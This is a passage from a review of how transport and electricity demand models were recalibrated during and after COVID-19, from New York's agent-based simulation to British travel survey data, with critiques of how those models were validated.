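Huang and colleagues print $2+\alpha$ instead of 2 in the second term, which overstates the noise. Raising $\alpha$ increases the first term because the correction lags further behind the drift, but reduces the second because the correction averages over more days. With daily steps of 3 passengers and chance variation of 10, the typical error is 14.5 passengers if $\alpha$ is 0, 11.6 if it is 0.7, and 14.0 if it is 0.95.

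Real data show the same pattern. The researchers trained models on 2019 data and forecast the next hour's demand from January to June 2020, for taxis and shared bicycles in New York and Chicago and for shared bicycles in Boston, Toronto and the San Francisco Bay Area. They tried many values of $\alpha$ in New York and Chicago. Forecasts there were most accurate when corrected by only part of the previous day's error, and the best value of $\alpha$ differed between datasets. Correcting by the whole error did poorly, and for Chicago's bicycles it was worse than not correcting at all.

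Since nobody can know the best $\alpha$ in advance, their program runs four values and gives more weight to those that have recently forecast well. One of the four makes no correction, so the program can return to the original model when nothing has changed. With one of the three models they tested, this method cut the average error by 42% for New York's taxis but only 2% for Boston's bicycles. Some rival methods that retrain part of the network did worse than not updating at all. One raised the error for Chicago's taxis from 1.4 trips per zone per hour to 3.5.

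These errors are all for forecasts that give a single best guess. An operator deciding how many spare buses to keep also needs a range of likely values, and *CONTINA* (2025) points out that researchers studying how to adapt to changed traffic patterns have focused less on ranges.

Recent input data can partly substitute for refitting when a model forecasts only a short way ahead, because a station that is nearly empty at 8:45 will probably be nearly empty at 9:00. *DST-TransitNet* (Wang and Shalaby, 2024) used the Bogotá data, with training counts from before July 2018, but forecast only the next 15 minutes, from the previous five hours of counts and the counts at the same time a week earlier. Its error was 0.094 in normal times and 0.15 in the pandemic. Errors for 15-minute and daily counts aren't directly comparable, but this rise is far smaller than for any of the static daily models.

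The model still reproduced some pre-pandemic patterns. At the start of one pandemic week, it predicted a morning peak at a station that had none. When Wang and Shalaby used its forecasts as inputs to predict three hours ahead, its error during the pandemic grew by 36%.

### Monthly ridership on American metros

Budgeting requires forecasts for months ahead, when the latest counts will be out of date. In *A comparison of time series methods for post-COVID transit ridership forecasting*, Hightower, Ziedan and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods on monthly ridership of American heavy rail systems, mostly metros, from January 2002 to December 2023. Four of the methods were versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing, each with and without first separating out the seasonal cycle. The other three were a neural network, a hybrid, and TBATS, which allows for complex seasonal cycles.

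For the period before March 2020, 82% of the models had an average error below 10%, and 43% had one below 5%. For the period since then, about half were below 10% and only about a tenth below 5%. Fitting the methods to the whole series gave roughly the same results as fitting them to the pandemic and later months alone, so 18 more years of data did not help much.

The ranking of the methods also changed. *A Comparison of Time Series Methods for Post-COVID Transit Ridership Forecasting* (Hightower, 2024), a master's thesis, used the same data with slightly different shares. In that thesis, the neural network did poorly before the pandemic and relatively well after it. The hybrid did relatively well in every period, so it is a safer choice for an agency that can't tell which kind of period it is in.

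Hightower and colleagues conclude that the old ridership patterns had not returned at most agencies. That is probably right, but two other things would also have raised the errors. The later series has at most 46 months, so each calendar month appears no more than four times. Lower ridership also makes the same miss a larger percentage error. A forecast that is off by 500,000 passengers has a 5% error if 10 million travel and a 10% error if 5 million do. Cutting the earlier series to the same length would show how much of the difference comes from having less data.

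### Live data on what people are doing

All the transport forecasts above rely mainly on past values of the series they forecast. Electricity forecasters have a similar task. They usually forecast demand for each hour of the next day from the weather, the calendar and recent demand, and lockdowns disrupted their models in the same way. They tried adding a direct measure of people's behaviour.

Ruan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems*, tested three machine-learning methods on New York City's demand up to the end of June 2020. They compared refitting the models with adding a term for the previous day's mobility, measured from phone locations:

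| Average error | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 21 March 2020 | 3.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| After 21 March, model unchanged | 8.6% | 8.2% | 10.8% |
| Refitted with new observations | 8.7% | 8.2% | 10.7% |
| With confirmed infections added | 7.3% | 8.9% | 6.9% |
| With mobility added | 5.3% | 6.2% | 6.8% |

Adding mobility data cut the errors by 25–40%, while refitting the models barely reduced them. Refitting probably helped less than in Bogotá because the models had few lockdown days to fit. The researchers set the forecasting task two weeks after the state of emergency began, whereas the Bogotá models were refitted repeatedly for more than a year.

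Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020), in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, isolated the effect of mobility data more cleanly. They fitted two neural networks to the same 76 days, from 15 February to 30 April 2020, but gave only one of them mobility data from Google and Apple. They tested both on the first half of May in 12 American and European regions. The average error across the regions was 11.3% without mobility data and 5.4% with it, and the network with the data did better in every region.

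In seven of the 12 regions, the network refitted to the 76 days without mobility data did worse than one fitted to 2018 and 2019 and never updated. Seventy-six days is very little data to train a network on, and both refitted networks did worse in the second test week than in the first.

Chen and colleagues dealt with the shortage of data by training one network on several regions, with some layers shared and others specific to each region. This lowered the average error to 3.1%, close to what grid operators achieved before the pandemic. Because regions eased their restrictions at different times, the combined data covered a wider range of mobility levels than any one region had experienced. Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, similarly used Italy's earlier lockdown to anticipate changes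 in French demand. Learning from a place that locked down first is one of the few ways to prepare a model for a sudden change that is not yet in its local data, though it only works if people in both places respond alike.

Today's mobility is a good enough input for forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, but forecasting demand two months ahead requires a forecast of mobility too. Chen and colleagues note that no such mobility forecasts existed. To project Seattle's demand for July 2020 and January 2021, they had to assume either that mobility would recover to 90% of normal or that it would stay where it was. Office occupancy explained Chicago's ridership very well, but using it to predict ridership months ahead would likewise require a forecast of occupancy.

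Mobility data help less in forecasting transport use than in forecasting electricity demand, because they measure travel, which is close to what transport forecasters are trying to predict. Phone location data might still improve forecasts of bus passengers by showing, for instance, that people are back in their offices but driving there. Such detail is not always available, and *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) describes diverse mobility data as sparse and difficult to obtain.

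### Which days to test on

Some studies report much higher accuracy in the pandemic than the Bogotá researchers found. *Forecasting public transit ridership amidst COVID-19* (Zeb, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes four LSTM models that predict daily transit ridership from seasonal data, restrictions and infection statistics, and reports an $R^2$ of 0.96. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in ridership that a model explains, in this case 96%.

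In a pandemic, a very crude model can reach that figure. Suppose ridership averages 100 on normal days and 20 in lockdown, with equally many days of each and chance variation of 8. A model that knows only whether a lockdown is in force has

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{8^2}{40^2 + 8^2} = 0.96$$

It explains none of the variation within the lockdown, where its typical error is 40% of the average ridership.

The choice of test days can also make a model look more accurate than it would be in real forecasting. If researchers pick test days at random, most of them fall between training days, so the model can estimate ridership on 15 April using data from 14 and 16 April. An operator making a forecast on 14 April has no data for the 16th. Zeb and colleagues report the 0.96 in their abstract but don't say there how they chose the test days, so the figure is not evidence that their models could have forecast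 the following week. Even if all the test days came after the training days, anyone using such a model to forecast next month's ridership would first have to forecast that month's restrictions and infections.

Movaghar, Jenelius and Hunter (2025), in *Machine learning framework to estimate ridership loss in public transport*, tested seven methods on ten years of data from one Stockholm bus line. They cross-validated each method by dividing the data into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. The best method, which averages the most similar cases in the data, had an $R^2$ of 0.65, and they used it to estimate that the line lost 49% of its ridership in 2020 and 82% in 2021. Estimating the loss in 2021 requires forecasting, from data before the pandemic, what ridership would have been without it. The relevant test is to hide whole later years and predict them from earlier ones,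 because dividing the data into ten parts at random would not show how well a method forecasts later years.

Testing on the last days of the data isn't always enough either. Zhu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Traffic Congestion Prediction*, forecast daily congestion on freeways in Alameda County, California. They divided July 2019 to March 2021 into periods before, during and after the lockdown, fitted separate models to each, and tested every model on the last fifth of its own period. The lockdown was the easiest period to predict. SARIMA's typical error was 2.8% of average congestion before the lockdown, 2.4% during it and 2.6% after it.

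These results are consistent with those from Bogotá, because none of these tests used data from before an abrupt change in traffic to forecast what came after it. The lockdown models were trained on roughly the first 75 days of the lockdown and forecast the last 19. Congestion is also easy to predict when traffic is light. Zhu and colleagues measured it as travel time divided by the travel time at 60 miles per hour, and that ratio stays near 1 whether traffic is at half or a quarter of its normal level.

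A fairer test gives the model only what a forecaster could have known on a given date, compares its forecast with what happened next, and repeats this from successively later dates. Errors just after a break should be reported separately, because a long average hides them. An average error of 0.2 over 60 weeks might mean a steady 0.2, or 0.9 for the first six weeks and 0.12 for the other 54. Inputs such as weather must also be realistic, so Chen and colleagues gave their models the forecast issued a day ahead instead of the temperatures that followed.

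## Simulations recalibrated during the pandemic

A forecaster can refit a time-series model using only new counts. To recalibrate a simulation of a whole city, modellers also need to explain why the counts fell, because the simulation has to determine which simulated people stay at home and how the others travel. Most modellers who adapted such simulations in 2020 first removed trips, then changed how the simulated people chose between modes until the totals matched.

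### New York's model before and during the lockdown

C2SMART, a transport research centre at New York University, already had an agent-based model of the city called MATSim-NYC. It represents 8.24 million residents as of 2016, who make about 31 million trips a day, and takes their daily plans from a 2010–2011 household travel survey. To save computing time, it simulates 4% of them, so each agent stands for 25 people. The agents choose among eight travel modes, and Manhattan residents have their own mode constants. Simulated ridership at ten subway stations differed from actual ridership by 8%, while the median error at fifteen traffic counters was 29%.

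In *Impact of COVID-19 behavioral inertia on reopening strategies for New York City*, Wang, He and colleagues (2020) adapted this model to the lockdown. For each industry, they set the share of workers who still travelled, based on the economists Dingel and Neiman's estimates of which jobs people can do from home. The share was 20% in professional services, 59% in public administration, 81% in construction and 86% in retail. The model selected the home workers within each industry at random, which put 44% of all workers at home. The researchers also removed all trips to schools and all secondary trips, such as shopping and leisure.

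The industry shares describe how many people could work from home, not how many actually went to work in April 2020. In the model, 83% of staff at theatres, hotels and restaurants still travelled to work because they couldn't do their jobs from home, even though the lockdown had shut many of those places.

Next the researchers refitted the mode constants to match the average falls from 23 March to 19 April 2020, which were 89% for the subway, 58% for driving and 76% for walking. The subway figure came from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the subway, and the other two came from Apple's data on requests for directions. A search algorithm changed the constants by small random amounts, ran the simulation, and moved them in whichever direction reduced the error. It stopped after 15 rounds, once the average error was below 10 percentage points.

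| Mode constant | Manhattan, before | Manhattan, refitted | Other boroughs, before | Other boroughs, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | 2.95 | 1.95 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Driving | −0.06 | 3.07 | −0.05 | 3.56 |
| Walking | 5.73 | 8.53 | 3.49 | 6.00 |
| Cycling | 0.44 | 1.94 | −1.35 | 0.00 |

In the refitted model, subway trips fell by 91%, car trips by 76% and walking by 68%. The model removed too many car trips, probably because it excluded all shopping trips, while New Yorkers still drove to the supermarket.

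The new constants are too large to reflect only fear of the subway. For a Manhattan resident, the constant for driving rose by 4.13 relative to transit. The model's sensitivity to cost there is 0.06 per dollar, so the change is equivalent to about $69 a trip, and few people can have been that afraid. The constants presumably also compensated for other errors in the model, such as simulated waiters who were still commuting.

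The researchers also fitted eight constants to only three citywide totals, none of which covered cycling or Manhattan on its own. Many other sets of constants would have fitted just as well. Because the transit constant fell by 1.00 for Manhattan residents and by 0.40 for people elsewhere, the researchers conclude that Manhattan residents turned away from transit more, but three citywide totals are very weak evidence for that.

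### Nine subway stations

The researchers also compared the model with turnstile counts at nine busy stations, out of the city's 472, for three weeks of the lockdown. Four of them show the range of errors:

| Station | Simulated passengers per day | Counted passengers per day | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square | 5,675 | 5,033 | +13% |
| Columbus Circle | 5,925 | 4,448 | +33% |
| Rockefeller Center | 1,850 | 2,451 | −25% |
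| Jackson Heights | 1,550 | 1,056 | +47% |

The average error across all nine stations was 8% when overestimates and underestimates were allowed to cancel out, and 21% when they were not. The second figure is a better measure of accuracy, and it is close to the original model's 19% for 2019. C2SMART considers an error of this size acceptable for citywide planning.

This is the best evidence in the model's favour. Cutting each station's 2019 ridership by the citywide 89% would have given an average error of 153%, because ridership fell far more at some stations than at others. Part of the model's remaining error is noise. The 1,550 simulated passengers at Jackson Heights are represented by only 62 agents, and a count that small varies by about 13% by chance.

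But the station counts come from the same weeks as the calibration data, so they can show whether the model put the remaining passengers in the right places during the lockdown, but not whether it would be accurate for any other month.

### A reopened city with lockdown preferences

New York State planned to reopen the city in four phases, and the researchers used the model to forecast travel in each. Construction and manufacturing workers returned in Phase 1, most office workers in Phase 2, and by Phase 4 all workers were travelling to work again. The researchers kept the mode constants at their lockdown values throughout. They call this behavioural inertia, meaning that people go on avoiding transit out of leftover fear, and describe the result as a worst case for transit.

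The forecasts first appeared in a white paper of June 2020 by Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2020), *Agent-based Simulation Model and Deep Learning Techniques to Evaluate and Predict Transportation*, with a warning that they might be extreme. For Phase 4 they were:

| Percentage of the level before the pandemic | Full transit capacity | Half transit capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Transit trips | 73% | 64% |
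| Car trips | 142% | 143% |
| Car trips to Manhattan | 257% | 277% |
| Bicycle trips | 104% | 123% |

(The 142% is a level. The later paper's abstract calls it an increase, but its own results give an increase of 42%.)

Halving transit capacity hardly changes the number of car trips in the city, because most of the displaced passengers cycle or travel some other way. But even a few more cars cause long delays on streets that are already full. The average car trip to Manhattan takes 29% longer than before the pandemic with transit at full capacity, and 60% longer with transit at half capacity.

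As evidence that lockdown preferences would last, the researchers cite a survey from Guangzhou, China, where 40% of former transit commuters had moved to cars, taxis or ride-hailing by early March 2020. The survey is relevant, but it covers only the first weeks of a reopening. The researchers also cite work by Ghader and colleagues on "social distancing inertia". According to *Systematic literature review on impacts of COVID-19 pandemic and corresponding measures*, this work found that Americans stopped reducing their travel after about two weeks, even though infections kept rising. That kind of inertia has little bearing on whether a person who has switched from the train to the car will switch back.

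### What New York's travellers did

New York entered Phase 4 on 20 July 2020, so the team could soon check its forecast. Wang, Tayarani and colleagues (2021), in *Mobility in Post-Pandemic under Social Distancing Guidelines*, reran the model with the August timetable and compared it with that autumn's data:

| Percentage of the level before the pandemic | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Transit trips, October 2020 | 77% | 41% |
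| Miles driven, October 2020 | 137% | 104% |
| Citi Bike trips, September 2020 | 110% | 101% |

The driving forecast was much less accurate than assuming no change, which would have been off by only 4 points. The transit forecast was more accurate than assuming a full recovery, but ridership was barely more than half of what the model predicted in a scenario meant to be a worst case.

The forecast was a worst case only in its mode constants. It was otherwise optimistic, because it assumed everyone would return to work. The team gives the same explanation, noting that in October many people were still working from home, and universities and indoor dining had not fully reopened.

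The researchers then ran twelve scenarios that combined old or pandemic mode preferences, full or half transit capacity, and normal commuting, home working or staggered hours. With pandemic preferences and full capacity, home working cuts driving from 128% of its old level to 78%. The trip shares in the report imply that transit use falls from 77% of its old level to roughly 47%. Home working therefore brings transit use close to the observed 41% but leaves driving far below the observed 104%.

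The team concludes that the real city was a mixture of two scenarios, one with home working and one with staggered hours, both with half the transit capacity. New York never imposed a capacity limit, so the researchers suggest that passengers were keeping their distance voluntarily. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it can be adjusted in enough ways to fit many different results, just as different causes could produce the same ridership in the earlier example.

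The home-working scenarios may also contain a mistake. The 2021 report lists 81% of construction workers and 20% of professional services workers as working from home, but in the original paper these are the shares who *travelled* to work. The report then multiplies them by 0.59, because 59% of home workers in a survey wanted to continue working from home. If the simulation used these numbers as printed, it kept 48% of construction workers at home but only 12% of professionals. This could explain the team's finding that home workers seemed to be mostly drivers.

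A better test would separate the model's errors from those in its inputs, as Rodier did in Sacramento. The researchers could give the April model the actual number of people at their workplaces in October, keep the mode constants unchanged, and check whether it predicts ridership near 41%. If it did, that would be evidence that lockdown preferences had lasted until October.

Five years later, the original forecast did come true in a way. The MTA puts average weekday subway ridership in 2025 at 73% of its 2019 level, but it attributes the gap to hybrid and remote work, which the forecast had set to zero. If people still feared the subway as they did in April 2020, weekend ridership should have suffered too, but it was at 88%. According to the MTA's *Focus on Ridership*, trips within Manhattan's business district in the autumn of 2021 were at 41% of normal and local trips in the outer boroughs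 were at 65%, a pattern that empty offices explain better than a general fear of trains.

Traffic counts at the city's crossings don't show the 42% increase in car trips. In December 2023 the MTA (2023) expected its bridges and tunnels to carry a record number of vehicles that year, but only 1.3% more than in 2019. AviationPros' *Port Authority Airports Post Third-Busiest Year Ever in 2025* puts traffic at the Port Authority's crossings in 2025 roughly level with 2019. These counts exclude trips within a borough, so they can't rule out a local increase. By 2025 a toll for driving into central Manhattan, which no model from 2020 included, was also affecting traffic. The MTA reports 12% fewer vehicles in the toll zone.

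### Budapest's four-step model

A simulation can be refitted without modelling millions of agents. *Impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic in the demand for urban transportation* (De Souza and Mátrai, 2022) adapted an existing four-step model of Budapest to the first wave, using mostly published figures.

The researchers changed trip generation with three multipliers. One reflected an estimate that 28% of Hungarian workers were working from home. Another set trips to and from places of education to zero. The third covered every other effect of distancing, and the researchers set it to 0.67, the value that made total trips fall by 35%. It therefore represents the part of the fall that home working and school closures did not explain. Like a mode constant, it provides no basis for predicting how it would change in the next wave.

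For mode choice, the modellers made bicycles more attractive and public transport less so, and increased simulated travellers' dislike of time spent in a bus or tram. They also increased the number of people in each car and made simulated drivers less willing to search for a parking space, because free parking had made spaces scarce. They left trip distribution unchanged.

The researchers couldn't match the observed mode shares without assuming fuller cars, which may mean their targets were inconsistent. The 35% drop came from vehicle counts on the Danube bridges, but they applied it to trips by all modes. Meanwhile, the car's share of trips rose from 43% to 65%. For every 100 trips before, 43 of them by car, there would now be 65, about 42 of them by car. Carrying almost as many people in 35% fewer cars would take about 50% more people per car, which seems unlikely during a lockdown. If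 the number of people per car stayed the same, total trips must have fallen by 57%.

De Souza and Mátrai validated the model against mode shares from the same source they had used to calibrate it, so the comparison shows only how closely the model fits the data it was adjusted to match. The fit was worst for cycling. They report less bicycle use in the refitted model than before, but counters in the city recorded 13% more bicycles in March than a year earlier. They cautiously conclude that four-step models can capture a pandemic with simple adjustments. They had some data for a harder test. In November 2020, traffic on the bridges was only 10% below the previous year, and ridership on two bus lines was down by 49% and 30%. Predicting those figures from November's restrictions would have shown whether the adjustments worked outside the weeks they came from.

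### Deleting trips around Rotterdam and The Hague

In a Delft master's thesis, *An activity-based modeling approach to assess the effects of activity-travel behavior changes*, Aronna Cruz (2021) took the individual daily schedules that an existing activity-based model had produced for the Rotterdam–The Hague area. He adjusted them using data on how often different kinds of people did each activity, and which modes they switched to, in four stages of the pandemic (March, July and October 2020 and January 2021).

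Averaged over the stages, people made 68% fewer tours (round trips from home) and 58% fewer trips to work than before the pandemic. In the strict lockdown of January 2021, work trips fell by 80%. Including each worker's sector made a big difference because between 74% and 99% of healthcare workers went to their workplace, depending on the stage, compared with 2–35% of office workers. A model that had the same share of workers in every sector stay home would get the total number of commuters right but put them in the wrong places.

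Most of the model's results agreed with other sources, which suggests that it tallies travel correctly. But its inputs already included observed changes in activities, so it was almost certain to reproduce the fall in travel. It can also only delete trips from the old schedules. It can't represent a new lunchtime walk by someone who now works at home, even though walking and touring was the most popular activity during the lockdowns. For the same reason, Aronna Cruz considers it poorly suited to future scenarios until it can add trips.

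### Bad data in a perfect model

All of these models took the state of the epidemic as given. An agent-based model can also simulate the epidemic itself, because it already tracks who is in the same bus, office or shop, and for how long. EpiSim, an add-on to MATSim from Berlin, uses these encounters to calculate each person's chance of infection:

$$p = 1 - e^{-\theta \sum_m s_m\, c_m\, q\, \tau_m}$$

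The sum runs over the infectious people $m$ whom the person meets. $s_m$ is how much virus $m$ sheds, $c_m$ is how close the contact is, $q$ is how much virus the person takes in (less with a mask), and $\tau_m$ is how long the two are together. The modeller adjusts $\theta$ until the simulated epidemic matches the recorded one.

Manout, El-Megzari and Ciari (2020), in *Modeling the COVID-19 Pandemic*, tested how much errors in those records matter. They simulated one complete epidemic in a hypothetical version of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with about 90,000 agents, and treated the result as the truth. Then they hid some of the infections, refitted the model to those that remained, and used it to forecast the rest of the epidemic. They repeated this for 54 combinations of reporting rate and length of record.

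When the records included only 10% of mild cases, the model overestimated the peak number of infections nearly threefold and the peak number of critical cases more than a hundredfold. This happened because leaving out mild cases inflates the estimated risk of serious illness. Suppose 1,000 people catch the disease and 50 become seriously ill. If officials record 90% of the serious cases and 10% of the mild ones, they count 45 serious cases among 140, so the risk of serious illness appears to be 32% instead of 5%. The model applies such inflated risks at each stage of the disease, and the errors multiply.

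Short records also made the model less accurate. With 15 days of data it overestimated peak infections threefold, and with 90 days it underestimated them by about 10%.

This experiment is useful because the same model had produced the "truth", so its structure was exactly right and all the error came from the data and the fitting. The fitting procedure caused some of the error because it penalised underestimates more than overestimates, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiment forecasts infections rather than travel, and its agents keep the same daily plans throughout. But if a transport model assumes that people respond to predicted infections, these errors carry over into its travel forecasts.

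### When risk changes travel and travel changes risk

Infections make people travel less, and less travel then slows the infections. New York's model left out this feedback and kept people's aversion to transit at its April level, whatever happened to infections afterwards.

A toy model shows what the loop does. Let $m$ be travel as a share of normal and $I$ the number of infected people per 10,000. Ignoring immunity, suppose that

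$$m_t = \frac{1}{1 + kI_t}, \qquad I_{t+1} = 2\,m_t^2\,I_t$$

$k$ measures how strongly people react to infections. At normal travel, each infected person infects two others in a week. We square $m$ because a contact requires both people to be out. Infections grow when travel is above 71% of normal and shrink when it is below, so travel settles at 71%.

The level at which travel settles doesn't depend on $k$, which represents how cautious people are. If $k$ is 0.01, it takes 41 infected people per 10,000 to bring travel down to 71%, and if $k$ is 0.02, it takes 21. More cautious people end up with fewer infections but travel the same amount. A modeller therefore needs infection data as well as the settled level of travel to estimate how cautious people are. If people react late, for example to infections from a month ago, travel and infections overshoot and move in waves.

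Few large simulations include this feedback. *Public Transport Under Epidemic Conditions* (Hiermann, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combined three models of Munich: one generates trips, EpiSim simulates the spread of infection, and an optimisation program assigns about 218,500 passengers to buses and trains without exceeding their capacity. The researchers compared the real restrictions of spring 2020 with scenarios ranging from no closures to near-total closure.

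On one weekday with no closures and half the usual capacity, tens of thousands of passengers could not travel, mostly in peak hours. Closing 10% of workplaces, schools and other facilities reduced that number substantially, because only the demand above capacity is left behind. In the earlier example, 120 people want to board buses with 90 places, so 30 are left behind. If 10% of the 120 stay at home, 108 remain and 18 are left behind, which is 40% fewer.

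These figures are probably a lower limit, because the program finds the best routes for all passengers together, and real passengers don't coordinate. However, passengers who find no place drop out of the calculation, whereas in the New York model they could switch to a bicycle or car. Hiermann and colleagues leave such changes of mode and route to future work, so neither crowding nor fear of infection affects how people in their Munich model choose to travel. Their epidemic curve matches official hospital figures well, but they had fitted it to hospital figures from the same period.

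In *Travel Behavior and Individual Choices in Infectious Disease Spread*, Cortes Balcells and Bierlaire (2024) let agents change their plans only when they learn that they are infected. Contacts determine each agent's exposure, which affects both the chance of infection and the decision to take a test. Agents who test positive stay at home for ten days and stop infecting others, while infected agents who are untested or get a false negative carry on as usual. The model simulates 800,000 people over three months in about 3 seconds, whereas a single New York scenario took about 7.5 hours.

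Their results are preliminary, and the main one, that areas with more testing and awareness had a more controlled spread, follows almost directly from the assumptions. The assumptions about test accuracy look doubtful. In the model, 65% of infected people test positive, but so do 17% of healthy people. If 1% of those taking a test are infected, 96% of the people sent home after a positive result are healthy.

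A larger gap affects travel forecasts. If 30% of infected people take a test and 65% of those test positive, only about a fifth of infected people change their plans. New York's subway lost 89% of its passengers in the spring of 2020, and most of them can't have had a positive test. They stayed away because of orders, closed workplaces or fear of catching the disease, so a travel model needs to include how healthy people respond to the risk around them.

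## What counts, surveys and the census show about lasting change

Most of the travel behaviour that these simulations tried to reproduce ended with the restrictions. The empty trains of April 2020 made forecasts wrong for some months, but if a trip rate never returns to its old level, every forecast that still uses the old rate will be wrong. Counts and surveys from 2022 onwards show which of the values that modellers hold constant remained wrong.

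### Fewer commuters and more walkers

England's National Travel Survey asks people to record a week of travel in a diary. In a review for Britain's transport department, Hanson and Simmonds (2024), in *Implications arising from the Covid-19 Pandemic for Transport Modelling and Appraisal*, report how trips per person in 2022 differed from the average for 2015–2019:

| | Commuting | Business | Shopping and personal business | Education | Leisure | All |
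|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | −12% | −42% | −15% | +5% | −3% | −12% |
| Bus | −34% | −56% | −54% | −8% | −40% | −39% |
| Rail | −33% | −51% | −20% | −12% | +6% | −22% |
| Walking | −6% | −28% | −1% | +11% | +54% | +22% |
| All modes | −17% | −42% | −18% | +3% | +9% | −8% |

Leisure trips rose 9%, almost entirely because people walked more. Leisure trips by car and bus fell, so the increase would add no trips to a model of roads and buses.

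Assuming a constant commuting trip rate was wrong even before 2020. Full-time employees in England averaged 379 commuting trips a year in 2002 and 323 in 2019. Across all workers, including the self-employed, the rate fell by about 1.1% a year. If that decline had continued from the middle of the 2015–2019 period, it would have produced about 5 points of the 17-point fall by 2022 without a pandemic. Shopping trips had also been falling, by about 1.4% a year.

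Hanson and Simmonds think the pandemic sped up an existing move from travel to the internet. The evidence is good for commuting. In the Scottish Household Survey, the share of workers who said they had worked at home on a particular day rose from 16% in 2019 to 31% in 2022. The share who travelled therefore fell from 84% to 69%, a drop of 18%, which is very close to the fall in English commuting. The evidence is weaker for shopping, because by 2022 the internet's share of retail sales was roughly back on its old trend.

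The 2022 diaries are also a shaky basis for exact percentages. Only 31% of eligible households took part fully, against 54% in 2019, and the Department for Transport's *NTS 2025* (2026) quality report tells users to treat 2020 to 2022 as standalone years. The Department for Transport's *NTS 2024* (2025) is a safer guide, because interviewers were visiting homes again and everyone still used the paper diary. In the table below, the 2019 figures for each purpose come from working backwards from the published percentage changes:

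| Trips per person per year | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuting | about 140 | 111 | 112 |
| Shopping | about 180 | 167 | 145 |
| Walks for their own sake | about 60 | 85 | 79 |
| All purposes | 953 | 922 | 841 |

By 2024 shopping trips were 8% below their 2019 level, about where the pre-pandemic trend would have taken them. Commuting was 21% below, and the trend explains only about 5 points of that. Total trips were down 3%, but the total includes 25 extra walks per person, such as dog walks. Most transport models leave such walks out, and without them the total fell by about 6%.

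Recorded trips fell by another 9% in 2025, but most of that fall was probably not real. The survey introduced a digital diary that January, and 74% of households used it. Recorded trips by car drivers fell by 9%, while traffic counts showed a 2% rise in car traffic. The Department for Transport found the largest effects in car trips and in walks of less than a mile. People filling in the diary for someone else in the household account for about a third of the decline, and the rest is unexplained. A trial with about 2,000 households had shown no clear effect on total trips, probably because the trial was too small.

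The change of questionnaire does not seem to have affected commuting and education trips, so the Department for Transport's figure for commuting in 2025, 20% below 2019, is usable, but the 19% fall in shopping is not. The department has since added a line to its charts to mark the break. A modeller who took new trip rates from the 2025 diaries without allowing for the break would carry the effect of the new questionnaire into decades of forecasts.

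### The same hours, a different mix

Transport modellers usually assume that the split of travel over the day stays constant, and this held for each trip purpose taken separately. Hanson and Simmonds compared the times of day at which people travelled in 2022 with those in 2015–2019 and found no marked change for any purpose.

Even so, the morning rush hour's share of daily passengers at London's rail termini fell, from about 15% in the hour from 8 a.m. to 12% by 2022. A change in the mix of travellers can cause such a fall even if nobody changes their hours. Suppose 100 commuters and 100 leisure travellers use a station each day, and 30% of the commuters but only 5% of the leisure travellers pass through in the busiest hour. That hour then has 35 of the 200 passengers, or 17.5%. If commuting falls by 17% and leisure travel rises by 9%, it has about 30 of 192, or 15.8%. A model with a separate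 time-of-day split for each travel purpose needs only new trip rates to reproduce this change, but a model with one split for all travel also needs a new split.

The average weekday became less representative of individual weekdays. In 2022, car traffic in the morning peak was 10% below its pre-pandemic level on Mondays, 6% below on Fridays and 5% below from Tuesday to Thursday. Roads were 16% busier late on Saturday morning than in the weekday morning peak, so a model that covers only weekday peaks now misses one of the busiest times of the week.

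### More driving and less delay in America

American roads show the same flattening. Moeinaddini's *Post-COVID Travel Patterns* (2026), the Caltrans review mentioned earlier, puts California's driving slightly above its 2019 level, but that figure is based on national totals, which were 1.9% higher in 2025. In Southern California, driving in June 2025 was at 97% of its pre-pandemic level, while hours of delay were at only 71%.

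The best evidence on peaks comes from 3,691 sensors on California's highways. Researchers compared 2016–2019 with February to August 2022, using occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the sensor. The busiest hour's share of the day's occupancy fell from 10.3% to about 9.7%, and each sensor recorded 14 fewer minutes of congestion a day. An agency that only counted vehicles could have missed this improvement. The busiest hour's share of the day's vehicles did not change significantly across the state, because more vehicles pass a sensor in an hour when traffic moves freely.

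In six Californian cities the morning peak split in two, with one peak at about 6:45 and another at about 7:45. Many people in finance, technology and other work that can be done at home had stopped travelling between those times. The people still on the road may have kept the same hours. In greater Los Angeles the afternoon peak moved from 5 p.m. to 3 p.m. between October 2019 and October 2021. School runs stand out more when fewer people drive home at five, but the researchers also think that some low-paid workers had changed their working hours. That would be a real change in timing, although data from 2021 are too early to show whether it lasted.

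America's national travel survey seems to show a much larger change. Trips per person fell from 3.37 a day in 2017 to 2.28 in 2022, while the average trip grew 18% longer. Together these figures imply that people travelled 20% less distance a day, which is hard to reconcile with the recovery in driving. The survey probably missed some trips. The Department for Transport notes that web diaries in several countries, including the United States, tend to miss short trips.

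Transit recovered much less than driving. In June 2025 Southern California's buses had 76% of their pre-pandemic ridership, its light and heavy rail 74% and its commuter rail 63%. Remote work explains part of this, but its effect measured during the pandemic is a poor guide to later travel. Moeinaddini cites an estimate, from data for April 2020 to October 2022, that each 1% fall in the number of people working on site cut driving by 0.99% and transit ridership by 2.26%. The share of Americans who usually work at home rose from 5.7% in 2019 to 13.8% in 2023, which leaves roughly 9% fewer on site. At the estimated rates, driving would have been 8 or 9% below its pre-pandemic level and transit about 19% below. Transit was 26% below in September 2023, and driving was 1% above in 2024. People who work at home now have places to go in the time they save, whereas most of those places were closed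 in 2020.

### Dividing the British fall among its causes

The pandemic may not account for all of the lost travel in Britain. Between 2019 and 2022 fuel became more expensive, bus fares rose faster than other prices, and operators ran fewer services. Hanson and Simmonds estimated the effects of these changes with elasticities, which give the percentage change in travel for a 1% change in a cause.

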